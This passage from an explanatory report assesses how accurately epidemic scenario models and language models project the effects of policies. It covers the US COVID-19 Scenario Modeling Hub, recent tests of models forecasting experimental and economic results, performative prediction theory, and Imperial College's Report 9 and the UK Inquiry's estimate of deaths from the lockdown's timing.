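The largest attempt to separate these errors is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023), which assessed the 14 rounds of projections that the Hub released to the public between February 2021 and November 2022. The Hub had issued nearly 1.8 million projections by late 2023. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the states and the whole country, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Almost every round had four scenarios, which combined two settings of one factor with two of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

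The designers usually chose the two settings so that the true value would fall between them. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 pairs of settings, and the true value fell between them in 14 of those. They found no good data on how much people complied with distancing rules and similar measures, so they could not check the assumptions about some of the most disputed policies of the pandemic.

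New variants reduced the projections' accuracy the most. In seven of the 14 rounds, an unanticipated variant became dominant before the projection period ended, on average 22 weeks into the period (median 16). The Hub also took an average of five weeks to publish projections after finishing a scenario. Omicron spread so quickly that the Hub cancelled one round before releasing it.

To test the models themselves, Howerton and colleagues matched scenarios to events as follows:

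1. They dropped every week after an unanticipated variant passed 50% of national infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario with data on vaccination and with published estimates of the variants' properties, and kept the closest one. If the data could not separate two scenarios, they kept both and gave them equal weight.
3. They compared the projections for those scenarios with the reported cases, admissions and deaths.

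This left 292 weeks for the comparison, 173 of which had two matching scenarios.

Each team had stated a range for every figure. If a team's 95% intervals are well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen, the true figure should fall inside them 95% of the time. The Hub's combined 95% intervals contained the true figure 79% of the time for cases, 80% for admissions and 78% for deaths. The paper's abstract describes coverage as "near target levels", which seems generous, because the true figure fell outside the intervals about one time in five rather than one time in 20. But the typical single model's 95% intervals contained the true figure only 40% to 42% of the time.

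### Why pooling helped

Most of the models were overconfident, and a good scoring rule punishes overconfidence heavily. For a 95% interval, the rule that Howerton and colleagues used is

score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

where a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives an interval of 1,000 to 3,000 admissions and the true number is 3,500. Its score is 2,000 + 40 × 500 = 22,000. A model with a wider interval of 500 to 4,000 scores just 3,500. The full score combines 11 intervals of different widths with the error of the middle estimate, so a team cannot do well by giving enormous ranges for everything.

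How the Hub combined the models also mattered. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another's is 4,000 to 5,000. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives 2,500 to 3,500, a range that is very unlikely under both models. The alternative, a *linear opinion pool*, averages the probabilities. It gives each model equal weight, so the combined interval runs from just above 1,000 to just below 5,000.

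Averaging the ends of the models' intervals makes sense if every model is an imperfect measurement of the same thing, since their errors tend to cancel. A linear opinion pool treats each model as a hypothesis about the epidemic that might be right. From its fourth round, the Hub used a trimmed version of the pool, which leaves out the highest and lowest probabilities at each point. The trimmed pool performed better than both the untrimmed pool and a method that takes the median of the models' interval ends.

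Howerton and colleagues compared the pool with the individual models on 42 tasks, one for each of the three outcomes in each of the 14 rounds. The pool ranked first on 19 tasks and in the top three on 39. Individual models sometimes beat it, but none did so reliably, and nobody knew in advance which model would win. Sherratt and colleagues found the same difference in spread at the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, where five teams produced projections for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain in July 2022. The pool kept a much wider range of possible epidemics than averaging did, including several separate peaks in Belgium. The less likely epidemics in that range may be the most useful part of the projection for a hospital preparing for a bad winter.

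Pooling cannot fix an error that all the models share. In two rounds in 2021, the scenarios were roughly right about how easily the Delta variant spread, but the pooled projections still got the timing and size of the Delta wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people who became less careful when cases fell in early summer. The pooled projections were much better for the first Omicron wave, when early data from South Africa informed the scenarios, and they tracked weekly figures well for three months.

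Overall, the Hub's projections beat assuming that current levels would continue by 39% to 58%, depending on the outcome. They did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, as expected, since those forecasters had much more recent data for most of the period. The projections correctly indicated whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They correctly predicted only 24% of the increases, when health departments most need a warning.

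Choosing the matching scenarios afterwards may also have inflated the Hub's score, because a forecaster can't submit four answers and be scored only on the most realistic one. Even so, matching didn't guarantee a good score. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the best projections, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 tasks. In the other 18, Howerton and colleagues suspect that the pooled projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

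### The difference between two scenarios

A health official deciding whether to recommend boosters needs to know how many admissions they would prevent, which is the difference between projections with and without boosters. Howerton and colleagues state that they did not assess this difference. Testing single scenarios reveals little about it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the government runs a booster campaign, and hospitals admit 80,000 people.

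| | Projected admissions without boosters | Projected admissions with boosters | Projected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Model 2 | 84,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| Model 3 | 125,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |

Models 1 and 2 both predicted the outcome perfectly, but one projects five times the benefit of the other. Model 3's prediction was 20,000 too high, but if boosters prevent a fifth of admissions, it gives a better estimate of the campaign's effect than Model 2 does. So Yang's condition is not strictly necessary either, because a model can be nearly right about a policy's effect on an outcome even when it is wrong about the outcome's level.

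The Hub was often used for this purpose. For example, two rounds in 2022 directly informed the US decision to recommend boosters for a wide range of ages. Runge and colleagues recommend that modellers run each pair of scenarios with the same random draws for everything except the policy, so that chance does not contribute to the difference between them. This makes the estimated difference more precise, but it will still be wrong if the model has the wrong figure for how well boosters work.

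Howerton and colleagues propose rerunning old projections with corrected assumptions. This would test the models better, but only for the policy the government followed. Checking a projected difference between policies requires a comparison group, such as similar regions that adopted a policy later, or a randomised trial. Most tests of language models' ability to predict such differences have used randomised experiments.

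### Language models and survey experiments

An analyst can ask a language model to predict the effect of any policy she can describe, even one for which there is no data. The model has been trained on descriptions of many past experiments and may be able to generalise from them. It may also repeat a memorised result or produce a number that is merely plausible.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. In such an experiment, some people might read a message in favour of vaccination while others read something neutral, and everyone then answers the same questions. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to simulate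 how a representative sample would answer under each condition, and took the difference between the simulated answers as the predicted effect.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 (where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) between language models' predictions and 476 measured effects. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants.

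To check for memorisation, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high, which is good evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that GPT-4 was reproducing results from its training data.

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Those predictions would correctly identify the best message. But a health department that only funds campaigns expected to raise vaccination by at least 3 points would fund one that raises it by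 2, because the model would predict 4.

The correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies (large studies that test many treatments at once), which covered 606 effects. Expert forecasters did about as well as GPT-4 on these. Bickley adds that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Pooling is therefore useful beyond epidemic models.

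Simulated answers can look realistic but be useless for predicting effects, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) suggests. A model might reproduce how many young and old people support a tax but mispredict how far an argument would shift either group. Ashokkumar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing predicted effects with measured ones.

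OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has replaced it several times, so its score is only limited evidence about current systems. Accuracy can change greatly from one generation to the next. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecast and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 experts.

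### Economic trials that the models could not have read

A newer test directly scores models' predictions of the size of effects from real economic interventions. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, collected economists' plans for studies whose results first appeared in 2026. She gave the plans to six models without internet access and asked them to predict the effects. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic. All but Astra now have newer successors in general use.

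To guard against memorised results, Vivalt tested each model only on papers that appeared after its reported knowledge cutoff, which for Astra meant May 2026 or later. She excluded a paper if any of its findings had come out earlier, for instance in a talk or on an author's website. She also required the models to report any result they recalled, and they reported recalling results from some of the excluded papers but from none of those she kept.

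Effects on wages and test scores come in different units, so Vivalt expressed errors in standard deviations (SD), which reflect how much an outcome varies between people. For a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half the population, one SD is 50 percentage points. On 862 questions from 21 papers, Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, or about 2.7 points for such an outcome.

That sounds impressive, but many real effects are small, so even someone who always predicted no effect would often be close. The squared errors allow a fairer comparison:

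| Method, on the same 862 questions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero and 39% lower than that of predicting the average. Models several months older had already achieved most of this improvement. The tendency to double the effects was also gone. The line of best fit between Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean the sizes matched.

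The models' stated uncertainty was surprisingly accurate. Their 80% intervals contained the reported effect between 75% and 83% of the time, except for GPT-5.1, at 65%. The intervals were also wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. An official could therefore use an interval's width to decide which policies most need a trial, as Vivalt suggests.

Vivalt's results call for caution for two main reasons. First, she began with 14,103 questions and could use only 1,459 across all periods, mainly because most had no clear match in the published papers. The remaining studies had detailed plans, which may make them easier to predict. Second, 37 of the 39 papers that passed her first screening reported experiments with some form of randomisation. The other two dealt with policies that governments had adopted in some places, namely bans on phones in schools and limits on buying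 sugary drinks with food benefits. Two papers are far too few to show how well the models predict such policies in general.

### Forty policies with known results

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the direction of the effects of 40 policies that economists and other social scientists had already evaluated in 11 countries. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered ten times per policy in each of five prompt styles. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6% were correct. Newer models have since superseded all four.

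This average combines two tests of different difficulty. For 14 of the policies, the models only had to answer yes or no to a stated claim, and they were right 98.7% of the time. For the other 26, they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and they were right 69.3% of the time. Accuracy on these harder questions varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 scoring 94.3% and GPT-4.1 scoring 51.7%.

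He was particularly interested in counter-intuitive results, such as the well-known finding that parents collected their children from daycare later after the centres introduced fines for lateness. The models predicted this correctly only 39% of the time, and they were right 38% of the time on whether laws that let people carry concealed guns increase violent crime. Across all the three-way questions, however, the models were right about as often when the result was counter-intuitive (69%) as when it was obvious (68.2%).

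Making the models reason step by step, rather than just asking them the question, raised their accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious results and by 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. The models may have started from the common-sense answer and then produced reasons for it.

| Prompt | All three-way questions | Counter-intuitive ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Think step by step" | 93.1% | 83.8% |
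| False claim that analysts agree there was no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

The last row may be the most worrying for public debate. When the prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, the models did about as well as random guessing. A campaigner could apparently have got a projection of no effect by asserting it in the prompt.

He's benchmark cannot show whether the models can project the effects of a new policy, because he deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in their training data. He argues that the models were not just recalling the answers, since they did no better on the more heavily cited studies, but this is fairly weak evidence when all the studies are prominent. The benchmark is a better test of whether a model can apply published findings, which is useful but much easier than predicting what an untried policy would do.

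### A platform changes its rules

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, came closer to testing policy in the ordinary sense. The Chinese social network Weibo lets users add corrective notes to other people's posts and reviews the notes before displaying them. Fan and colleagues examined five changes to this system between November 2023 and October 2025. One let more users contribute, and another introduced payments to contributors of 5 to 50 yuan for an approved note.

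For each change, they asked what would happen to the number of notes submitted, the number of contributors, the number of notes displayed, and reader engagement with those notes. Each question covered either the first two weeks or days 29 to 90. Four language models and twelve people answered the 40 questions with "increase", "decrease" or "stable", using the text of the new rules and data from before the change.

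| | First two weeks | Days 29 to 90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Twelve people, average | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

Astra is OpenAI's current flagship, while Google has since announced a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Astra's lead over the people is about seven questions out of 40. Chance could easily move a score by 15 points in either direction even if the questions were independent, and they concern just five events. The human figure is an average of individual scores, and pooling the twelve people's answers might have raised it, as pooling did for the epidemic models.

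The correct answers are partly projections. Nobody knows how many notes users would have submitted under the old rules, so Fan and colleagues estimated this from earlier trends and counted a change of less than 20% as stable. They do not claim that the new rules caused the differences. If Weibo began paying contributors because it foresaw a fall in interest, the correct answer would reflect both that fall and the payments. The test therefore measures something closer to conditional forecasting than to projection.

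Fan and colleagues also used the models to set up a simulation of daily activity after each change. The simulated and real daily figures were almost unrelated, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. A model that often predicts the right direction over three months may still not help a manager decide how many reviewers to schedule on a given day.

### From experiments to national policy

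Language models can probably already help with policies that work through people's immediate response to something they read. A tax office choosing between ten reminder letters, for example, has a problem that closely resembles the survey experiments GPT-4 could rank, and it can run a quick trial of the few letters that the model ranks highest. Vivalt's results extend this to a wider range of programmes, as long as they resemble the ones economists tend to test in trials.

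The case is much weaker for national policies such as a universal basic income or a new tax on capital. A survey experiment measures what people say a few minutes after reading a text, while a national policy works over years and prompts reactions from employers, landlords and later governments that a small experiment mostly misses. A model could therefore predict every such experiment perfectly and still fail to predict those reactions. Models also have far fewer national policies than experiments to train on.

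National policies usually combine several measures, and GPT-4 seems to have been worse at predicting combinations. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews earlier work, reports that in a replication of 154 psychology experiments, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. It also mentions about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that predictions of economic field experiments had important blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. Many disputed policies involve at least one of these.

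An analyst also can't correct the models' errors with a single rule, such as halving every predicted effect. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five recent models how much various changes to a machine-learning program would alter its score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. But all five underestimated the large effects, whereas GPT-4 had overestimated effects in surveys. Halving the five models' predictions would have made those underestimates worse.

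A convincing test must begin before governments act. Researchers would choose policies that a government was about to introduce in only some regions, preferably chosen by lottery. They would collect the models' projections for each option, with intervals, and publish them before any results came in. Comparing whole regions would show whether graduates of a training scheme were simply taking jobs from other local people, which a comparison of individuals would count as a success. If the scheme covered 10% of the unemployed in some regions and 80% in others, researchers could also see whether its effect shrank as coverage rose.

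The score should depend on the projected difference between the options, since policymakers need that difference to choose between them. The models would have to beat a prediction of no effect, the average effect of similar past policies, and the pooled judgement of experts. Before seeing the results, the organisers should also write down which events, such as a recession, would void a scenario. Distinguishing a forecaster who picks the right direction two-thirds of the time from one who does so half the time would take roughly a hundred separate policies, compared with Weibo's five.

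If language models did well on such a test, officials would have good reason to consult them about other policies that regions can try separately. The test would still be only indirect evidence of the models' accuracy on policies that a country must adopt everywhere at once, such as a new inflation target.

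## How a published prediction changes policy and behaviour

Publishing projections before a government acts allows a fair test of a model, but officials and the public can also read them and may behave differently as a result. A *performative effect* is a change in the world caused by making or publishing a prediction about it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, in which saying "I promise" is a standard example of performing an act by speaking.

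A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it helps bring about the predicted event, and *self-defeating* if publication helps prevent that event. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give hospital examples of both in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and she then dies. If a model predicts that a patient being discharged will soon return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps her well. Only the first prediction looks accurate afterwards, although both affected the outcome.

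A theory can also become more accurate because people use it. The Black–Scholes–Merton model prices options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites sociological research that found the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

### Officials, the public and the list of options

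Predictions about policy can have performative effects when officials act on them. For example, a government may order a lockdown after reading a projection that hospitals will otherwise run out of beds. The projection no longer describes what will happen, but it may still be correct about what would have happened without the lockdown. Similarly, in the pneumonia case, the patient's high risk at home was a good reason to admit them.

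Published projections can also change the public's behaviour, because people who read an alarming projection may stay at home whatever the government does. This changes the outcomes that the policies would have, which is a *second-order performative effect*, and it can make the projections wrong. Suppose each infected person passes a virus to 2.4 others if nobody takes precautions, and a lockdown would cut contacts by 60%. After the modellers publish their results, frightened people cut their contacts by 30% without a lockdown and would cut them by 75% with one.

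| | New infections per case, as projected | After people read the projections |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 2.4 | 1.68 |
| Lockdown | 0.96 | 0.6 |

Both projections were right until the modellers published them. The lockdown would still end the epidemic and doing nothing still would not, so the ranking of the policies would not change, but any estimate of deaths under either policy would be badly wrong.

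Third, published projections can change which policies people think are possible. Modellers choose which options to run, and an option with a cost estimate and a graph is easier to discuss than one without. Politicians may also design their policies around what the model can score, as Dutch parties do when they submit their programmes for official costing. Even if all the projections are accurate, this can do harm if nobody examines a better policy.

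### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

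Suppose a health agency forecasts the share of hospital beds that flu patients will fill next month. The higher the forecast, the more careful people are. If the agency announces p, the share that flu patients actually fill is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the agency announces 0%, people take no precautions and flu patients fill 60% of beds. If it announces 60%, people take precautions and flu patients fill only 30%. But if it announces 40%, the share of beds filled is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the forecast comes true. Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point*.

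Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, in which a poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome lies in a fixed range, say 0 to 1, and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. To prove this for a single number, suppose an agency announces 0. The outcome can't be lower than the forecast. If the agency announces 1, the outcome can't be higher. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome minus the forecast therefore moves continuously from zero or above to zero or below, so it must equal zero for at least one forecast.

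This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it, because the agency needs to know how people will react, and that may be harder to estimate than the flu. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. The theorem also doesn't rule out several correct forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The bank survives if everyone expects it to, but if everyone expects it to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, so a forecaster could be right in predicting either outcome.

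### Forecasting again and again

An agency that does not know the formula might simply announce last month's result as its next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. Compare the first formula with

f(p) = 0.88 − 1.2p

which also has its fixed point at 40%, since 0.88 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.4. In both cases the agency starts by announcing 50%.

| Announcement | With f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p | With f(p) = 0.88 − 1.2p |
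|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 35% | 28% |
| 3rd | 42.5% | 54.4% |
| 4th | 38.8% | 22.7% |
| 5th | 40.6% | 60.7% |
| 6th | 39.7% | 15.1% |

With the weaker reaction, the distance from 40% halves each time, so the forecasts settle there. With the stronger reaction, the distance grows by a fifth each time. Since the share of beds can't fall below zero, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 88%, and publishing either one leads to the other. A forecast of 40% would still be correct, but an agency that adjusts only for its latest error will move away from it.

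Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine-learning models that make a separate prediction for each person. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that arise once people act on its predictions. Retraining it on those data would therefore change nothing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

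ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, while γ and β describe the penalty used to train the model. Roughly, γ is how sharply the penalty curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how much the penalty's slope can change when the data or the model change. For a squared-error penalty in the hospital example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The first formula (ε = 0.5) meets it, but the second (ε = 1.2) does not. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions is dropped.

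In practice, agencies work with samples, and errors in one round affect later rounds. Under the first formula, an agency that announces 44% instead of 40% because of a faulty survey will push next month's outcome down to 38%. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to include these inherited errors in the stated uncertainty, for example when a government repeatedly adjusts a tax rate. In the paper's experiments, ranges that ignored the inherited errors contained the stable value much less often than they should have.

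An agency may also draw the wrong conclusion from a pilot. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a German employment service that tests risk scores in some offices before using them nationally. In the worst case, people in the pilot act in ways that confirm the model's predictions, but people in the rest of the country act in ways that make them wrong. The paper uses administrative records from 1975 to 2017 to illustrate that the more people the service sends on training because of its predictions, the weaker the guarantee that what it has learned applies to everyone else.

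### Stable forecasts can still be bad ones

A stable forecast is accurate about the outcomes it helped to produce, but a different forecast might have led to better outcomes, or to ones that were easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a school exam. Suppose that 60% of the students in one group and 40% of those in another would pass if the school forecast a 50% chance of passing for every student. Also suppose that forecasts affect confidence, so that each 10 points above 50% raises a student's chance of passing by 2 points and each 10 points below lowers it by 2.

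The stable forecasts are 62.5% and 37.5%, and both come true. If the school exaggerates and announces 66.7% and 33.3%, the pass rates become 63.3% and 36.7%, so each forecast is wrong by over 3 points. But the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because students' results are easier to predict when pass rates are further from 50%. Part of this improvement comes from the forecast causing more of the weaker students to fail.

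Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data people see there never contradict the model. So a good record of accuracy doesn't show that a published forecast did no harm. An extreme case is a bank that fails because everyone expected it to.

### A forecast that cannot come true

Governments often act when a number crosses a threshold, and the outcome then changes abruptly. Suppose a government will order a lockdown if the forecast is that patients will fill more than 50% of hospital beds. Patients will fill 70% of beds without a lockdown and 20% with one.

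- If the agency announces 0.5 or less, there is no lockdown and the share is 0.7.
- If the agency announces more than 0.5, there is a lockdown and the share is 0.2.

Suppose a government imposes a lockdown only when the published forecast is above 0.5, and the outcome will be 0.7 without a lockdown and 0.2 with one. No single published forecast can then come true. If an agency publishes 0.7, the government locks down, the outcome is 0.2, and the agency looks far too pessimistic. If it publishes 0.2, the government does nothing, the outcome is 0.7, and the agency looks reckless. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's theorem doesn't apply because it requires the outcome to change continuously with the forecast, and here the outcome falls by 0.5 when the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.51. Both conditional projections remain correct whatever the government decides, provided that publishing them doesn't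 change people's behaviour.

Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions schools whose counsellors give extra attention to students with a predicted probability below a fixed cut-off. He proves that even with such thresholds, a forecaster can be calibrated by choosing the forecast at random. In the lockdown example, the agency could announce 0.5 about 60% of the time and a number just above 0.5 the rest of the time. The average outcome would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which matches the average forecast.

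Randomising forecasts would be a terrible way to run a health agency, because whether there was a lockdown would depend on chance. Perdomo stresses that such forecasts can be valid by the usual statistical tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In one of his examples, the calibrated forecaster always announces a probability of about 50% and has an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to about 0.01, because people's reactions would make the event almost impossible or almost certain. Perdomo's result answers Morgenstern's claim that a valid public forecast is impossible, but it does not help a government decide whether to lock down.

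### The Imperial College report

Report 9, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020, is the best-known case of a projection that may have changed a national policy. The team made its projections for Great Britain with CovidSim, a simulation in which individuals meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community.

| Strategy | Measures | Projected deaths |
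|---|---|---|
| No action | None, and no spontaneous change in behaviour | About 510,000 |
| Mitigation | Isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Suppression | Distancing for everyone and isolating cases, plus closing schools and universities, household quarantine or both | Several thousand to several tens of thousands over two years, for versions with closures |

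Mitigation was meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it, and was close to the British government's approach at the time. In the projections, it halved deaths and cut peak demand for hospital care by about two thirds, but patients would still have needed about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Suppression was meant to shrink the epidemic, but the government might have had to maintain or repeatedly reintroduce the measures for 18 months or more, until a vaccine arrived. Projected deaths under suppression varied widely with how infectious the virus was and how quickly the government reimposed restrictions when cases rose.

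Critics later compared the half-million figure with the much lower number of deaths and called the model a failure. According to a blog post by White, Ferguson conceded that so many deaths were "never really going to happen". But Report 9 gave the figure for a scenario with no controls or voluntary precautions, which it called unlikely. Because Britain did take action, the actual death toll could not show that the figure was wrong.

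van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, examine the report's influence on scientific advisers, on ministers and on individuals. They consider the influence on advisers and ministers well documented and the influence on individuals more speculative.

According to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which guided Britain's early response to COVID-19, at first described ways to achieve various goals without recommending one. By 9 March it was recommending that the government use some combination of measures to mitigate the epidemic. On 18 March, two days after it first discussed the Imperial paper, it made a single recommendation, to close schools immediately so that hospitals would not be overwhelmed. Birch suggests that a graph in the paper may have been the first time some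 members saw how far demand for intensive care would exceed the number of beds.

The main evidence that the report influenced ministers is the timing. The government changed its policy on 16 March, the day the report came out, and introduced almost all of the recommended measures over the following days. Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people that day to avoid non-essential contact and travel, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home.

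The effect on individuals is harder to trace. In many places people reduced their contacts before governments told them to, and news coverage of the projections may have been one reason. The coverage may also have affected how people followed the rules. A limit of one visitor per household allows someone to see the same friend every time or a different friend every night, and the virus spreads very differently in the two cases. CovidSim's results depended heavily on how much the modellers assumed distancing would reduce contacts, and a frightening graph of those results could have changed the actual reduction.

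Van Basshuysen and colleagues also discuss possible later effects. The belief that the Imperial model had been too pessimistic may have made ministers more reluctant to order the short "circuit-breaker" lockdown that SAGE, using new projections, was calling for in autumn 2020. The modellers' focus on deaths and intensive-care beds may also have drawn attention away from the economic and psychological harms of restrictions.

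### Did the report change British policy?

There are good reasons to doubt that the report had as much influence as its timing suggests. In late February, British newspapers had already reported an official worst case of about half a million deaths, so the headline figure was not new. On 13 March, three days before publication, SAGE noted that data had been arriving late and that Britain probably had more cases than previously thought. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that he and others in Downing Street had concluded by 14 March that the existing plan would overwhelm hospitals. Cummings had an interest in appearing to have been right, but other evidence also points to a change of mind that weekend.

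Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March and Spain on 14 March, both without Report 9. Even if the Imperial team had published nothing, the British government would have seen those lockdowns and faced the same rise in hospital admissions, so it would probably have imposed its own lockdown in March.

Report 9 explains that the team had concluded only in the previous few days that suppression was necessary, after data from Italy and Britain roughly doubled the expected demand for intensive care. Ministers were receiving news from the same hospitals, so the bad news could have caused both the report and the change of policy, and the report may have had little effect of its own.

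The Imperial report probably affected the timing and public justification of the change more than the decision that change was necessary. A new estimate of intensive-care demand would help an undecided minister decide. Advisers had been discussing the Imperial team's work before it was final, so the publication date is a poor guide to when its influence began. An effect on timing could still have mattered greatly, because in a fast-growing epidemic a few days affect thousands of lives.

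### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It judged the response "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. It found that the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether by introducing measures such as isolation and distancing sooner, but that by late March it had no choice but to impose one. It also stated that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March, a week before the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

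This projection is about the past and closely matches one that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College published in 2021. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. Even if the model is right, an earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. The estimate also covers only the first wave, and a country with fewer early infections would have had less immunity when the next wave arrived.

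The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit had already disputed Knock and colleagues' model in 2021. It let the transmission rate change direction only at selected dates, most of them tied to government announcements or measures. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a more flexible curve and corrected some of the assumed delays between infection and hospital admission. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates.

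Their criticism weakens the claim that the legal order, rather than the previous week's voluntary measures, accounts for the 23,000. It does not show that acting earlier would have saved few lives. Infections were doubling every few days in early March, so introducing all the measures a week earlier would have prevented many deaths, whichever measures reduced transmission most. It remains uncertain how many deaths ministers could have avoided by issuing an order instead of advice on 16 March.

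The estimate also requires an assumption about how people would have responded to an earlier order. By 23 March they had seen a week of government warnings, reports from Italian hospitals and the Imperial projections. Many had not seen these by 16 March and might have complied less. If the projections helped persuade people to stay at home, part of the lockdown's effect was also an effect of publishing Report 9, and neither model separates the two.

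### Carbon removal in climate models

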